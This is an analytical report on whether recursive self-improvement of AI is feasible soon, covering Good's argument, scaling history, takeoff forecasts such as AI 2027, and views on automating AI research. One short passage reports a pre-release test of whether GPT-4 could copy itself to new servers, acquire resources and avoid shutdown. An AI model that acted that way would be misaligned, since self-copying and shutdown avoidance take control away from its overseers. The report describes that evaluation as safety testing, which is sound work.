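# Recursive self-improvement in AI: what the evidence since GPT-4 shows about its near-term feasibility

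## What recursive self-improvement means and how language models get better

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems improve their successors, which then improve their own. If each generation does AI research better than the one before, progress could speed up without anyone adding researchers or computers. For decades the idea concerned machines that nobody knew how to build. It became a practical matter after March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 is a large language model, a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text and can then write prose and computer code. The companies that build such models now use them to write software, run experiments and fix faults while developing the next model. People disagree about how far this can go and how soon, partly because they use "recursive self-improvement" for several different claims.

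### Good's argument and its gap

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long, and to the statistician I. J. Good, who described the mechanism in 1959. The classic version is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
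2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself.
4. Each better machine can do the same in its turn.
5. So machine intelligence "explodes" and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good's passage only implies step 4. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper from the research organisation Forethought, states it explicitly.

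The move from step 4 to step 5 is disputed. Good thought that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author works at the AI-testing organisation METR, gives two reasons it might not. Improvements may become harder to find, or the process may run short of something that intelligence alone cannot supply.

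The pace of recursive self-improvement depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Suppose a machine takes 12 months to design a successor that thinks twice as fast. If each doubling takes the same amount of work, the second machine takes six months, the third takes three, and infinitely many generations fit into two years. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, the extra speed exactly offsets the extra work, so every generation takes 12 months and growth is steady. If each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, the second machine takes 18 months and the third takes 27, so progress slows down even though every machine is better than its designer.

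Steps 1 to 4 hold in all three cases, so Good's conclusion also requires the difficulty of improvements to grow more slowly than the designer's ability. This premise is empirical, and the record of other technologies gives reason to doubt it. Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from farming to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to keep improving at a steady rate. But AI, unlike wheat, can do some of the research needed to improve it. Whether it does enough to offset the growing difficulty is an open question.

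### From "seed AI" to a company and its models

Cunningham and colleagues credit the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement" and think he may have coined it, though they could not establish who did. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined a "seed AI" as an AI built for self-understanding, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. The *Seed AI* entry on the discussion site LessWrong describes a program that starts with little intelligence and repeatedly rewrites its own source code, without human help, until it reaches or passes the human level. Yudkowsky thought a very rapid rise in intelligence was the most likely outcome, and he urged designers to plan for one that took weeks or hours.

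In a 2008 post, he went further and argued that a self-improving process should either level off or "FOOM", and that progress at anything like a human pace was extremely unlikely, according to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*. This is plausible for a process with no outside resources, the case covered by the arithmetic above, because steady growth then needs an exact balance between difficulty and ability. But if a company adds staff and chips every year, progress can stay steady for a long time even when the process would fade on its own.

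Language models also differ from the seed AI in that their abilities sit in their weights, billions of numbers set by training rather than written by hand. The code that runs a model is short by comparison, and rewriting it does not add to the model's abilities. A reader raised this objection in a comment on *Hard Takeoff*, another Yudkowsky post, arguing that the working code would probably be small and efficient already and that the mind would come out of a learning process. Good had expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which is closer to what happened. To get a better language model, a company changes the training and runs it again, usually over weeks or months and on a great many chips, which produces a new model. So the "self" that improves is a company together with its models, though researchers also build programs that edit themselves.

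Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ in how much of the work the models must do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also includes cases in which humans still do almost all the work. People who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun or is years away. The broader definition is better for sorting evidence, with "full automation of AI research" as the term for the case in which no human work remains.

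### Four claims that people confuse

Cunningham and colleagues mostly avoid the phrase and define four narrower terms. People often treat evidence for one as evidence for the next.

A feedback loop exists when a system's outputs become its later inputs. AI has met this weak condition for a long time. Between 2023 and 2025, for instance, Anthropic's staff asked chatbots for short pieces of code and copied the results into their text editors while building the next chatbots. This was a feedback loop, even though no chatbot of the time could have run the research.

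The next claim is that AI research is automatable, meaning that AI can by itself make technical improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at the same cost. Companies might still keep their human researchers because of regulation or slow adoption. Even if AI did all the research, progress would not necessarily accelerate. Suppose a laboratory has a fixed stock of chips that can complete forty large trial runs a year. Its AI agents, which are language models that work in a loop with tools, write thousands of proposals, but only forty can be tested each year. Later agents choose better proposals to test, but good ideas also become scarcer, and the two effects cancel out.

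Acceleration is self-sustaining if AI systems can keep progress speeding up even when outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power, stop growing. Formally, a one per cent rise in the efficiency of the methods must raise the rate of new improvements by more than one per cent. The speed-up in AI progress so far does not establish this, because the outside inputs have been growing very fast. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year over 2023–2025, and that the computing power used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Self-sustaining acceleration does not require full automation, since a fixed number of researchers with steadily improving tools could also achieve it. The four claims therefore do not form a strict sequence.

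An intelligence explosion, in this strict sense, means that AI capabilities become infinite in a finite time. Self-sustaining acceleration does not always lead to this. Suppose each generation of models takes six months to train and test, and some measure of ability doubles with the first generation, triples with the second, quadruples with the third and so on. After three years the measure has risen 5,040-fold, and progress keeps accelerating, but the measure is finite on every date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this is true however quickly the improvements grow, as long as the time per generation stays fixed. For capabilities to become infinite in a finite time, the time per generation has to shrink towards zero.

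Hardly anyone expects a literal infinity. In the same paper, such formulas describe a period of growth that some limit would eventually end. The 5,040-fold increase would look much like an explosion to anyone living through it, so the third claim seems to matter more in practice than the fourth. In everyday use, "intelligence explosion" often has a looser meaning too, which is any very fast, very large rise.

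### How a language model gets better, and where AI takes part

Pre-training comes first and is traditionally the largest stage. The network starts with random weights and predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a passage. A procedure then adjusts every weight to make the right answer slightly more likely, and repeats this over trillions of words. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used, each a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. AI contributes to this stage mainly through engineering. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude the problem with few instructions, and in about two hours it found the obscure debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days.

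Data matters as well as the amount of computation. Staff filter out junk, collect material on subjects where text is scarce, and produce new examples. Language models can do much of the filtering and writing. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering the pre-training text gives a company a one-time gain. Data for later training stages looks easier to expand, and the work of preparing it looks easier to hand over to AI.

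The main later stage of training is reinforcement learning (RL). The model tries a task, such as solving a mathematical problem or fixing a broken program, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. RL works best on verifiable tasks, where a computer can check the result, for example by running tests on code. Someone has to build the tasks and the scoring, though AI systems could help design them. Where no automatic check exists, another model can grade the attempts, but its mistakes then become part of the training.

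A company can also get better answers from a finished model by using more computation when it answers. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning, or produces several solutions and picks one. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the extra computation is needed again for every question. AI can help by rewriting the software that runs the model so that the same chips do more work. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to contribute most to jobs of this kind, because the result is easy to check by running the new version and timing it.

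Language models also improve through better algorithms, which include the layout of the network, the rule that adjusts the weights and the underlying code. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a given level of ability requires. By one measure in Cunningham and colleagues, the compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. Doubling efficiency is worth roughly as much as doubling training compute, and it requires no new factory, which is why most arguments about a fast loop concern software. With every release, Anthropic has the new model speed up code that trains a small AI model, and by April 2026 its best model achieved a much larger speedup than a skilled researcher does in a working day. However, the company sets the goal and the scoring method in advance. A new network layout is harder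 to judge, because someone has to train a model with it to find out whether it helps.

All these improvements come from experiments, trial runs that test an idea before a company commits a full training run to it. Experiments use most of the computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. According to Anthropic, Claude can match or outperform skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but humans remain clearly better at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Anthropic is judging its own product, largely from internal data that outsiders cannot check. Its admission that humans are better at these choices goes against its commercial interest, so that is somewhat easier to believe than its claim about carrying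 out experiments.

### The time horizon and the ECI

Two measures of ability recur in the evidence on whether any of this has made progress faster.

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a chosen success rate, usually 50 or 80 per cent. Task length is the time a skilled human needs. METR estimates this time for a set of mostly software tasks, fits a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses the chosen rate.

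The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model, so that readers can compare models that did not all take the same tests. Scores are meaningful relative to one another. In the figures that Cunningham and colleagues use, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

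Both measures have flaws, and they show only what a model can do on set tasks. The strength of the loop depends on how much the model speeds up a laboratory's work, which neither of them measures.

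## What people expected after GPT-4, and how scaling went

### GPT-4 and the spring of 2023

GPT-4 came with evidence that a company could forecast some of what a bigger training run would buy. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the method. Researchers trained a series of small models, which used 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute than GPT-4, and fitted a curve to their results:

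L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the loss, the model's error when it predicts the next piece of text, and C is the training compute. The constants a, b and c come from the fit. Since b is negative, the first term shrinks as compute grows, while c is error that no amount of compute removes. If each tenfold increase in compute removed a fifth of the remaining removable error, a 10,000-fold increase would remove about 59 per cent of it in total. Each tenfold increase removes less error than the last, but by a predictable amount. OpenAI made its forecast shortly after the main run began, and GPT-4's final loss was very close to it.

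People can't tell from a lower loss what a model will be able to do, so OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. The team left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest one. This method only works on problems that small models sometimes solve, because there is no trend to extend if their pass rate is zero. No small model could do AI research, so nobody could use small models to forecast when a large one would.

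GPT-4 scored in around the top 10 per cent of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored in around the bottom 10 per cent. GPT-4 was much weaker at hard programming. It solved 3 of 45 hard problems from the practice site LeetCode, and its rating on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, was below the fifth percentile.

Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose testing team later became METR, tested whether the model could copy itself to new servers, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. According to the safety document OpenAI published with the model, the early versions it tested were ineffective at this. The test was only a rough check because the testers had not trained the model for the task or seen the final version.

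Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, made a bolder claim in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (March 2023). They argued that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human. They relied heavily on striking examples they had picked themselves, and they found that the model did badly on problems that require planning ahead. The same month, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, but no leading company paused.

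On Metaculus, a site that pools its users' predictions, the median forecast for the arrival of the first general AI system also moved from around 2040 in late 2022 to the early 2030s by mid-2023.

AutoGPT, a free program released at the end of March 2023, was the first popular attempt to make GPT-4 work on its own. The user typed in a goal, and the program prompted GPT-4 for a plan, carried out the first step, such as a web search, then passed the result back to the model and prompted it for the next step. AutoGPT became one of the most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub within weeks, but users found that it repeated itself, lost track of the goal and rarely finished anything substantial. GPT-4 was too unreliable to run this loop, which later agents use in much the same form. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and can't repair its mistakes, finishes a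 50-step task only about 8 per cent of the time.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how long AI would take to go from useful to superhuman. The framework that Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, set out in early 2023 treats ability as rising continuously with training compute and better algorithms. It built on Bio Anchors, a model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra that used comparisons with the brain to estimate when someone could afford to train a human-level AI. Davidson added feedback from AI to AI research. His argument runs roughly as follows:

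1. Some amount of effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would suffice to train an AI that can do every human job. A smaller amount would suffice for an AI that can do 20 per cent of jobs, weighted by economic value.
2. Spending, better chips and better algorithms push effective compute from the smaller amount towards the larger.
3. AI that can do some jobs can also do some of the work of designing chips and algorithms, so these improve faster.
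4. The last part of the gap therefore takes less time than the first.

Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that Davidson predicted about three years from the 20 per cent mark to the 100 per cent mark, and significantly superhuman AI within another year. To illustrate the feedback, suppose the gap is a factor of 10,000 in effective compute, which grows tenfold a year. Without feedback, crossing the gap takes four years. If AI help doubles the pace from the halfway point, it takes three, with two years for the first factor of 100 and one for the second. The time depends mostly on the size of the gap and how much AI help speeds up the work, and nobody had measured either in 2023.

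Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, later checked the inputs to Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts, in a passage that a reader quoted under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Both had come close on how much companies would spend and how much computation a dollar would buy. But they had assumed that algorithmic efficiency would improve by 30 per cent a year, and Alexander puts the true figure at 200 per cent. Over four years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by about 3 and the second by 81. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of an old image-recognition task, where researchers had already found the easy improvements. The low estimate made the forecasts too slow, but it is weak evidence for or against Davidson's feedback step, because faster algorithmic progress could come from more researchers and more computers as easily as from AI help.

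### Aschenbrenner's addition

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay series from June 2024, reached a much wider audience with a simpler calculation. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* notes that OpenAI had fired him in April 2024 and that he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays. He therefore had a financial interest in the conclusion, although his arithmetic is easy to check.

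In the first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner counts orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, which can be added together. If compute and efficiency each grow 100-fold (two orders of magnitude), effective compute grows 10,000-fold (four). He adds them up for the four years before GPT-4 and for the period to the end of 2027.

| Orders of magnitude | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
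|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 3.5 to 4 | 2 very likely, 3 plausible |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess 5 |
| "Unhobbling" | text predictor to chatbot, no number | chatbot to agent, no number |

His best guess of five orders of magnitude is slightly more than his trends give. He estimated that compute and efficiency each grow by half an order of magnitude a year, which adds up to four orders of magnitude over four years. Reaching five requires a training cluster costing over $100 billion or more algorithmic discoveries than expected.

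"Unhobbling" is his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools or letting it reason step by step. He admitted he couldn't put these gains on the same scale, but he had some evidence that they were large. On METR's agent tasks, the GPT-4 base model succeeded 5 per cent of the time. The further training GPT-4 had at release raised this to 20 per cent, and later training, better tools and a better surrounding program raised it to nearly 40 per cent. So some of AutoGPT's problems could be fixed without a bigger model.

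Aschenbrenner then had to turn this total into a prediction about what work models could do. He likened GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and argued that another jump of the same size would lead to models that outperform people with doctorates. He concluded that it was "strikingly plausible" that models could do the job of an AI researcher by 2027. Compute and efficiency have units and past trends, but he has no data for this step, because no measurement links a given number of orders of magnitude to the ability to do research. Comparisons with students don't provide this link. GPT-4 beat most students at exams but failed at long tasks that a competent office worker finishes every week, so an expert-level exam score in 2027 wouldn't establish that a model could run a research project. OpenAI's scaling forecasts don't provide it either, since they covered only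 text prediction and programming problems that small models could sometimes solve.

Aschenbrenner also thought that millions of automated researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. This assumes that adding research labour without a matching increase in chips for experiments would still produce much faster progress.

Aschenbrenner did take one obstacle seriously, the limited supply of text. Meta's Llama 3 had trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and one large public crawl of the internet contained only about 30 trillion after the simplest duplicates were removed. Repeating text in training helps for a while, but the gains fall to almost nothing after about 16 repetitions. Aschenbrenner expected laboratories to get round this with synthetic data and reinforcement learning (RL). He pointed to AlphaGo, which learned Go from human games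 and then became superhuman by playing against itself. He also suggested that a small amount of RL might teach models to plan and correct their own errors over much longer chains of thought.

*Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, a more cautious forecast made before GPT-5, identified money, land and electricity as the main constraints. It predicted that if GPT-5 could not do research, growth in spending would fall back towards historical rates for some time and most further gains would come from software. It also suggested that AI might need several more orders of magnitude of compute to do research, because research tasks take so long. This forecast and Aschenbrenner's both treat the ability to do research as the point at which growth could start to sustain itself, but they disagree about whether ordinary scaling will reach that point before funding becomes harder to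 get.

### From bigger pre-training runs to reinforcement learning

Doubts about pre-training appeared in the press in November 2024. The technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued.

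OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Training it took more chips than OpenAI had in any one cluster, so engineers spread the work across several, according to a talk by the company's chief system architect excerpted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. The model cost customers 15 times as much as GPT-4o for input and 10 times as much for output. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model, and saw this as a disaster.

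GPT-4.5 was a commercial disappointment, but the scaling trend may well have held. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow compared it with the trend in Meta's Llama 3 models. Meta released eight text-only versions within eight months, from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, so they differed greatly in compute and probably little in method. From the relationship between their compute and benchmark scores, tmychow estimated how much GPT-4.5 should have gained from ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, and it gained at least that much. The estimate is rough because it uses one company's models to judge another's, but it is evidence against the idea that pre-training had stopped working. Expectations were also too high for a tenfold increase. According to *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, pre-training compute increased roughly a hundredfold from GPT-3 to GPT-4. By Aschenbrenner's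 way of counting, GPT-4.5's tenfold increase was half a generation.

By then OpenAI had a cheaper way to improve its models. In September 2024 it released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, compared with 12 per cent for GPT-4o. It announced a stronger successor, o3, that December.

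The Chinese company DeepSeek published a cleaner comparison in January 2025 with its R1 model. To make an experimental version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to an existing pre-trained model without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. The model's score on the same exam rose from about 16 per cent to 71 per cent. The pre-training had not changed, so the gain must have come from the reinforcement learning, whether it taught the model new abilities or drew out ones it already had.

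These results changed where companies put their compute. When GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, many expected a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but experienced testers found it an incremental improvement, according to Wildeford's *GPT-5*. Transformer estimated that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training compute if OpenAI had kept to its old pattern. Epoch AI, in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, concluded that the new model needed less than its predecessor because OpenAI had focused on scaling the later stages of training. This outside estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute, which includes experiments, still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

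A run ten times the size of GPT-4's gave roughly the expected gain, but the resulting model was worse value than smaller ones with better later training. This is strong evidence against the view that larger pre-training runs alone would be enough. It is not evidence that ability had stopped rising, and people who read the reports of late 2024 as the end of rapid progress were wrong. In March 2025 Todd forecast that pre-training, reinforcement learning, extra computation at answering time and better agent programs would all keep delivering gains. When he reviewed the forecast in October 2026, in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, all four had done so far (Todd, 2026).

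Aschenbrenner's forecast was partly right. He correctly predicted that unhobbling would matter and that RL would enable longer reasoning, and o1 appeared three months after he wrote. But training compute grew more slowly than he expected. In early 2026, the best guess of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, was that no company had yet made a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, though the group was very unsure. If so, training compute grew by about one order of magnitude in nearly three years, while his trend implied about one and a half.

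RL also brought the fastest gains in programming, because much of that work can be checked automatically. Programming is one of the main skills AI companies need for their own research, so the shift to RL matters for recursive self-improvement in a way that compute totals don't measure.

### AI 2027 and its mechanism

The AI Futures Project published its scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025, when reasoning models were new. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. The company automates its coding by early 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of that year. The lead writer, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI in 2024, and in 2021 he had written a well-regarded forecast of the years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a co-author, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Eli Lifland, another co-author, said in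 an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. The dates followed Kokotajlo's median forecast at the time the writing began, while Lifland put the key coding milestone around 2030.

The quantitative argument is in a 2025 supplement, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025). It starts from a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do all the coding in AI research as well as a leading company's best engineer, and 30 times as fast. The company can run 30 copies of it for every researcher it employs. For each later milestone, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would need to reach it without AI help, using a fixed stock of chips. They also estimated how much the AI available at the time would speed up algorithmic progress, and ran a simulation in which this speed-up grows between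 milestones.

| Milestone | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Human-only time to the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 times | n/a | April 2028 |

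In the second row, for example, 19 years of human work would take about nine months at 25 times the normal speed and about four weeks at 250 times. The simulated time is between the two, at around four months, because the speed-up grows as the work proceeds.

The forecast holds training compute fixed, so it concerns self-sustaining acceleration through better software alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would make the coding part of research about 100 times faster, but they expect only a fivefold gain overall, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments, interpret them and decide what to try next. If coding takes half of a research cycle, even instant coding only doubles the pace. Their fivefold estimate also includes other savings, such as more flexible choices about which projects to run.

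The later rows depend far more on guesswork. The 95-year estimate for the last step has an 80 per cent interval from 2.4 years to a million years, and the interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. The speed-up of 25 rests mainly on surveys of AI researchers about hypothetical situations. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. The mechanism is coherent, and their numbers for the early steps are at least arguable, but their dates for the later steps are mostly intuitions set out in a form that others can inspect.

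### How reality has compared

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's checkable predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Overall, the quantities it graded had moved at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. The scenario's rapid phase begins at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the pace, those 21 months become about 32, which moves the start to late 2027. The group then allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, which moved the start to mid-2028.

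The average hides large differences:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, the scenario had the best model going from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. The actual figure was 74.5 per cent.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario.
- METR's 80 per cent time horizon grew at 104 per cent of the pace in a typical run of the model behind the scenario, but at 66 per cent of the pace on the graph that the team had published, which contained an error.
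- The speed-up of AI research from AI help was far behind. As one of the forecasters explained on Second Thoughts, its score was only 17 per cent mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start.

The last item matters most for recursive self-improvement, but it is the least reliable because nobody had measured the speed-up directly. The team first lengthened its forecasts. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because it expected less help from AI before that point. By April 2026, progress in coding agents had led Kokotajlo and Lifland to reverse part of that change.

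AI Futures Project compared reality with the scenario again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August. It put progress at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, up from its previous estimate. The group had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmarks where reality had lagged, so the higher figure doesn't by itself show that progress had sped up. It judged the scenario's early-2026 section, "Coding Automation", very accurate. The mid-2026 section, in which China brings its AI projects together in a national push, looked wrong.

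Other forecasts made around the same time overestimated some developments and underestimated others. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, a forecaster found that their December 2024 predictions had been somewhat too high on benchmark scores for 2025 and much too low on AI revenue. Todd reviewed the 18 months of progress up to October 2026 and found that superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) and the public had underestimated it the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while leaders of AI companies had been a little too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

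A more basic objection to these scores is that benchmarks and time horizons may not track real research work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared the forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could handle at an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend would suggest. Naam's data cover only a few months and leave out most of Anthropic's work, but they come from the setting the scenario describes. If he is right, a score of 70 to 90 per cent overstates how closely AI research has followed the scenario. The gradings so far also cover only the period before the scenario's main claim, that research would speed up fivefold and then far more. That speedup starts with a superhuman coder, which the forecasters still expected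 to be in the future in their August 2026 update.

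## Three views of where AI-assisted research is heading

Most people who have thought hard about whether AI research could speed up as it does in *AI 2027* hold one of three views. The first is that AI will soon do most AI research, and progress will then speed up sharply. The second is that AI helps with research, but not enough for the speedup to sustain itself. The third is that language models are the wrong kind of system to drive such a speedup. The views overlap in places, and some well-known people changed their minds during 2026.

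### AI will soon do most of the research

The most detailed case from inside a laboratory is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company. They concentrate on whether AI can take over the research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), concentrate on what would happen afterwards. With one estimate from a group of senior researchers, their arguments fit together like this:

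1. Most progress in AI is incremental: researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again.
2. AI already does much of this work, and every ability that the companies can measure is still rising.
3. Good judgement about which problems matter is probably one more ability that models lack for a time and then acquire.
4. Once AI matches expert researchers, a company can run the equivalent of millions of them.
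5. This much extra effort would improve algorithms faster than improvements get harder to find, even on a fixed stock of chips.
6. So AI will soon do most AI research, and progress will then speed up sharply.

Favaro and Clark base the first premise on the field's history. Ideas as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's leading language models, arrive years apart, with mostly patient engineering in between. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a related point, quoted by the economics blogger Noah Smith in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. Patel compares AI research to mathematics, where models have gone from failing at four-digit addition to solving famous open problems, largely through persistence that no person could match.

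The comparison is helpful but incomplete. Mathematicians can check a formal proof with little effort, while a researcher with a new idea for training often has to pay for a training run to test it. We also can't infer how much breakthroughs matter from how rare they are. If a few ideas produced most of the gains, AI could do nearly all the work between those ideas and humans would still be responsible for most of the progress.

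The second premise has plenty of support. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, notes that within four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. By September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he thought that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects it within a few years based on internal results, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *An Alien Mind*, a commentary on Pachocki's essay of the same name. Pachocki reasons that computing power makes models more capable, so they contribute more to their own development. He thinks this process could sustain the current speed of progress, according to Key4biz's *Capo scienziato di OpenAI avverte*. That claim is weaker than the conclusion above, which requires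 progress to accelerate.

There is less evidence for the third premise. Favaro and Clark point out that models once failed to explain jokes or work out what people believe, but later learned to do both. They admit that nobody knows whether today's training methods can produce good research judgement, and that it might take a new kind of network. Even if models never acquire this judgement, they think each researcher could direct far more work than before, and that this would still produce "compounding acceleration".

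The arithmetic supports only part of this. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Favaro and Clark themselves cite, the part of a job that hasn't sped up limits the pace of the whole. If choosing directions takes 5 per cent of the work and AI makes the other 95 per cent instant, research goes 20 times as fast. After that enormous one-time gain, the same staff could speed up further only by choosing faster or handing over some of the choosing. Anthropic already has a small version of this problem, because its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

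The estimate of millions of researchers comes from a white paper whose authors include the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. In one scenario they describe, a year's worth of advances takes weeks, according to Olson (2026) in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* lists the steps optimists envision. AI would first automate its own research, then produce data and practice environments for its successors, then find a learning method as efficient as a human's. It would then learn new fields quickly and need only a little human data to confirm that it had learned them.

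Hinton and his co-authors call an intelligence explosion far from certain, and list shortages of computing power, diminishing returns and slow training runs among the things that could prevent it. Eth and Davidson looked at past progress in algorithms and concluded that the feedback could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. They found too little evidence to say that a fixed stock of chips, or the time training takes, would stop it. Either could still do so, which makes the fifth premise much less secure than the first two.

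### The feedback is real but too weak

The fullest recent case for the second view comes from Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*. He accepts that AI is helping to improve itself and asks whether even complete automation would set off runaway growth. Others have reached similar conclusions from economics and from studies of how technologies spread. Their combined argument is:

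1. AI already speeds up AI research, and it may one day do all of it.
2. Each improvement is harder to find than the last, so even a steady pace takes more and more effort.
3. Companies have kept up the pace by adding researchers, chips and money very fast, and by using better AI.
4. AI workers still need chips for experiments and data from the real world, so adding more of them helps less and less.
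5. On current evidence, a better model adds less to research than the next improvement demands.
6. So the feedback helps progress along, but it can't keep progress speeding up once the outside inputs stop growing.

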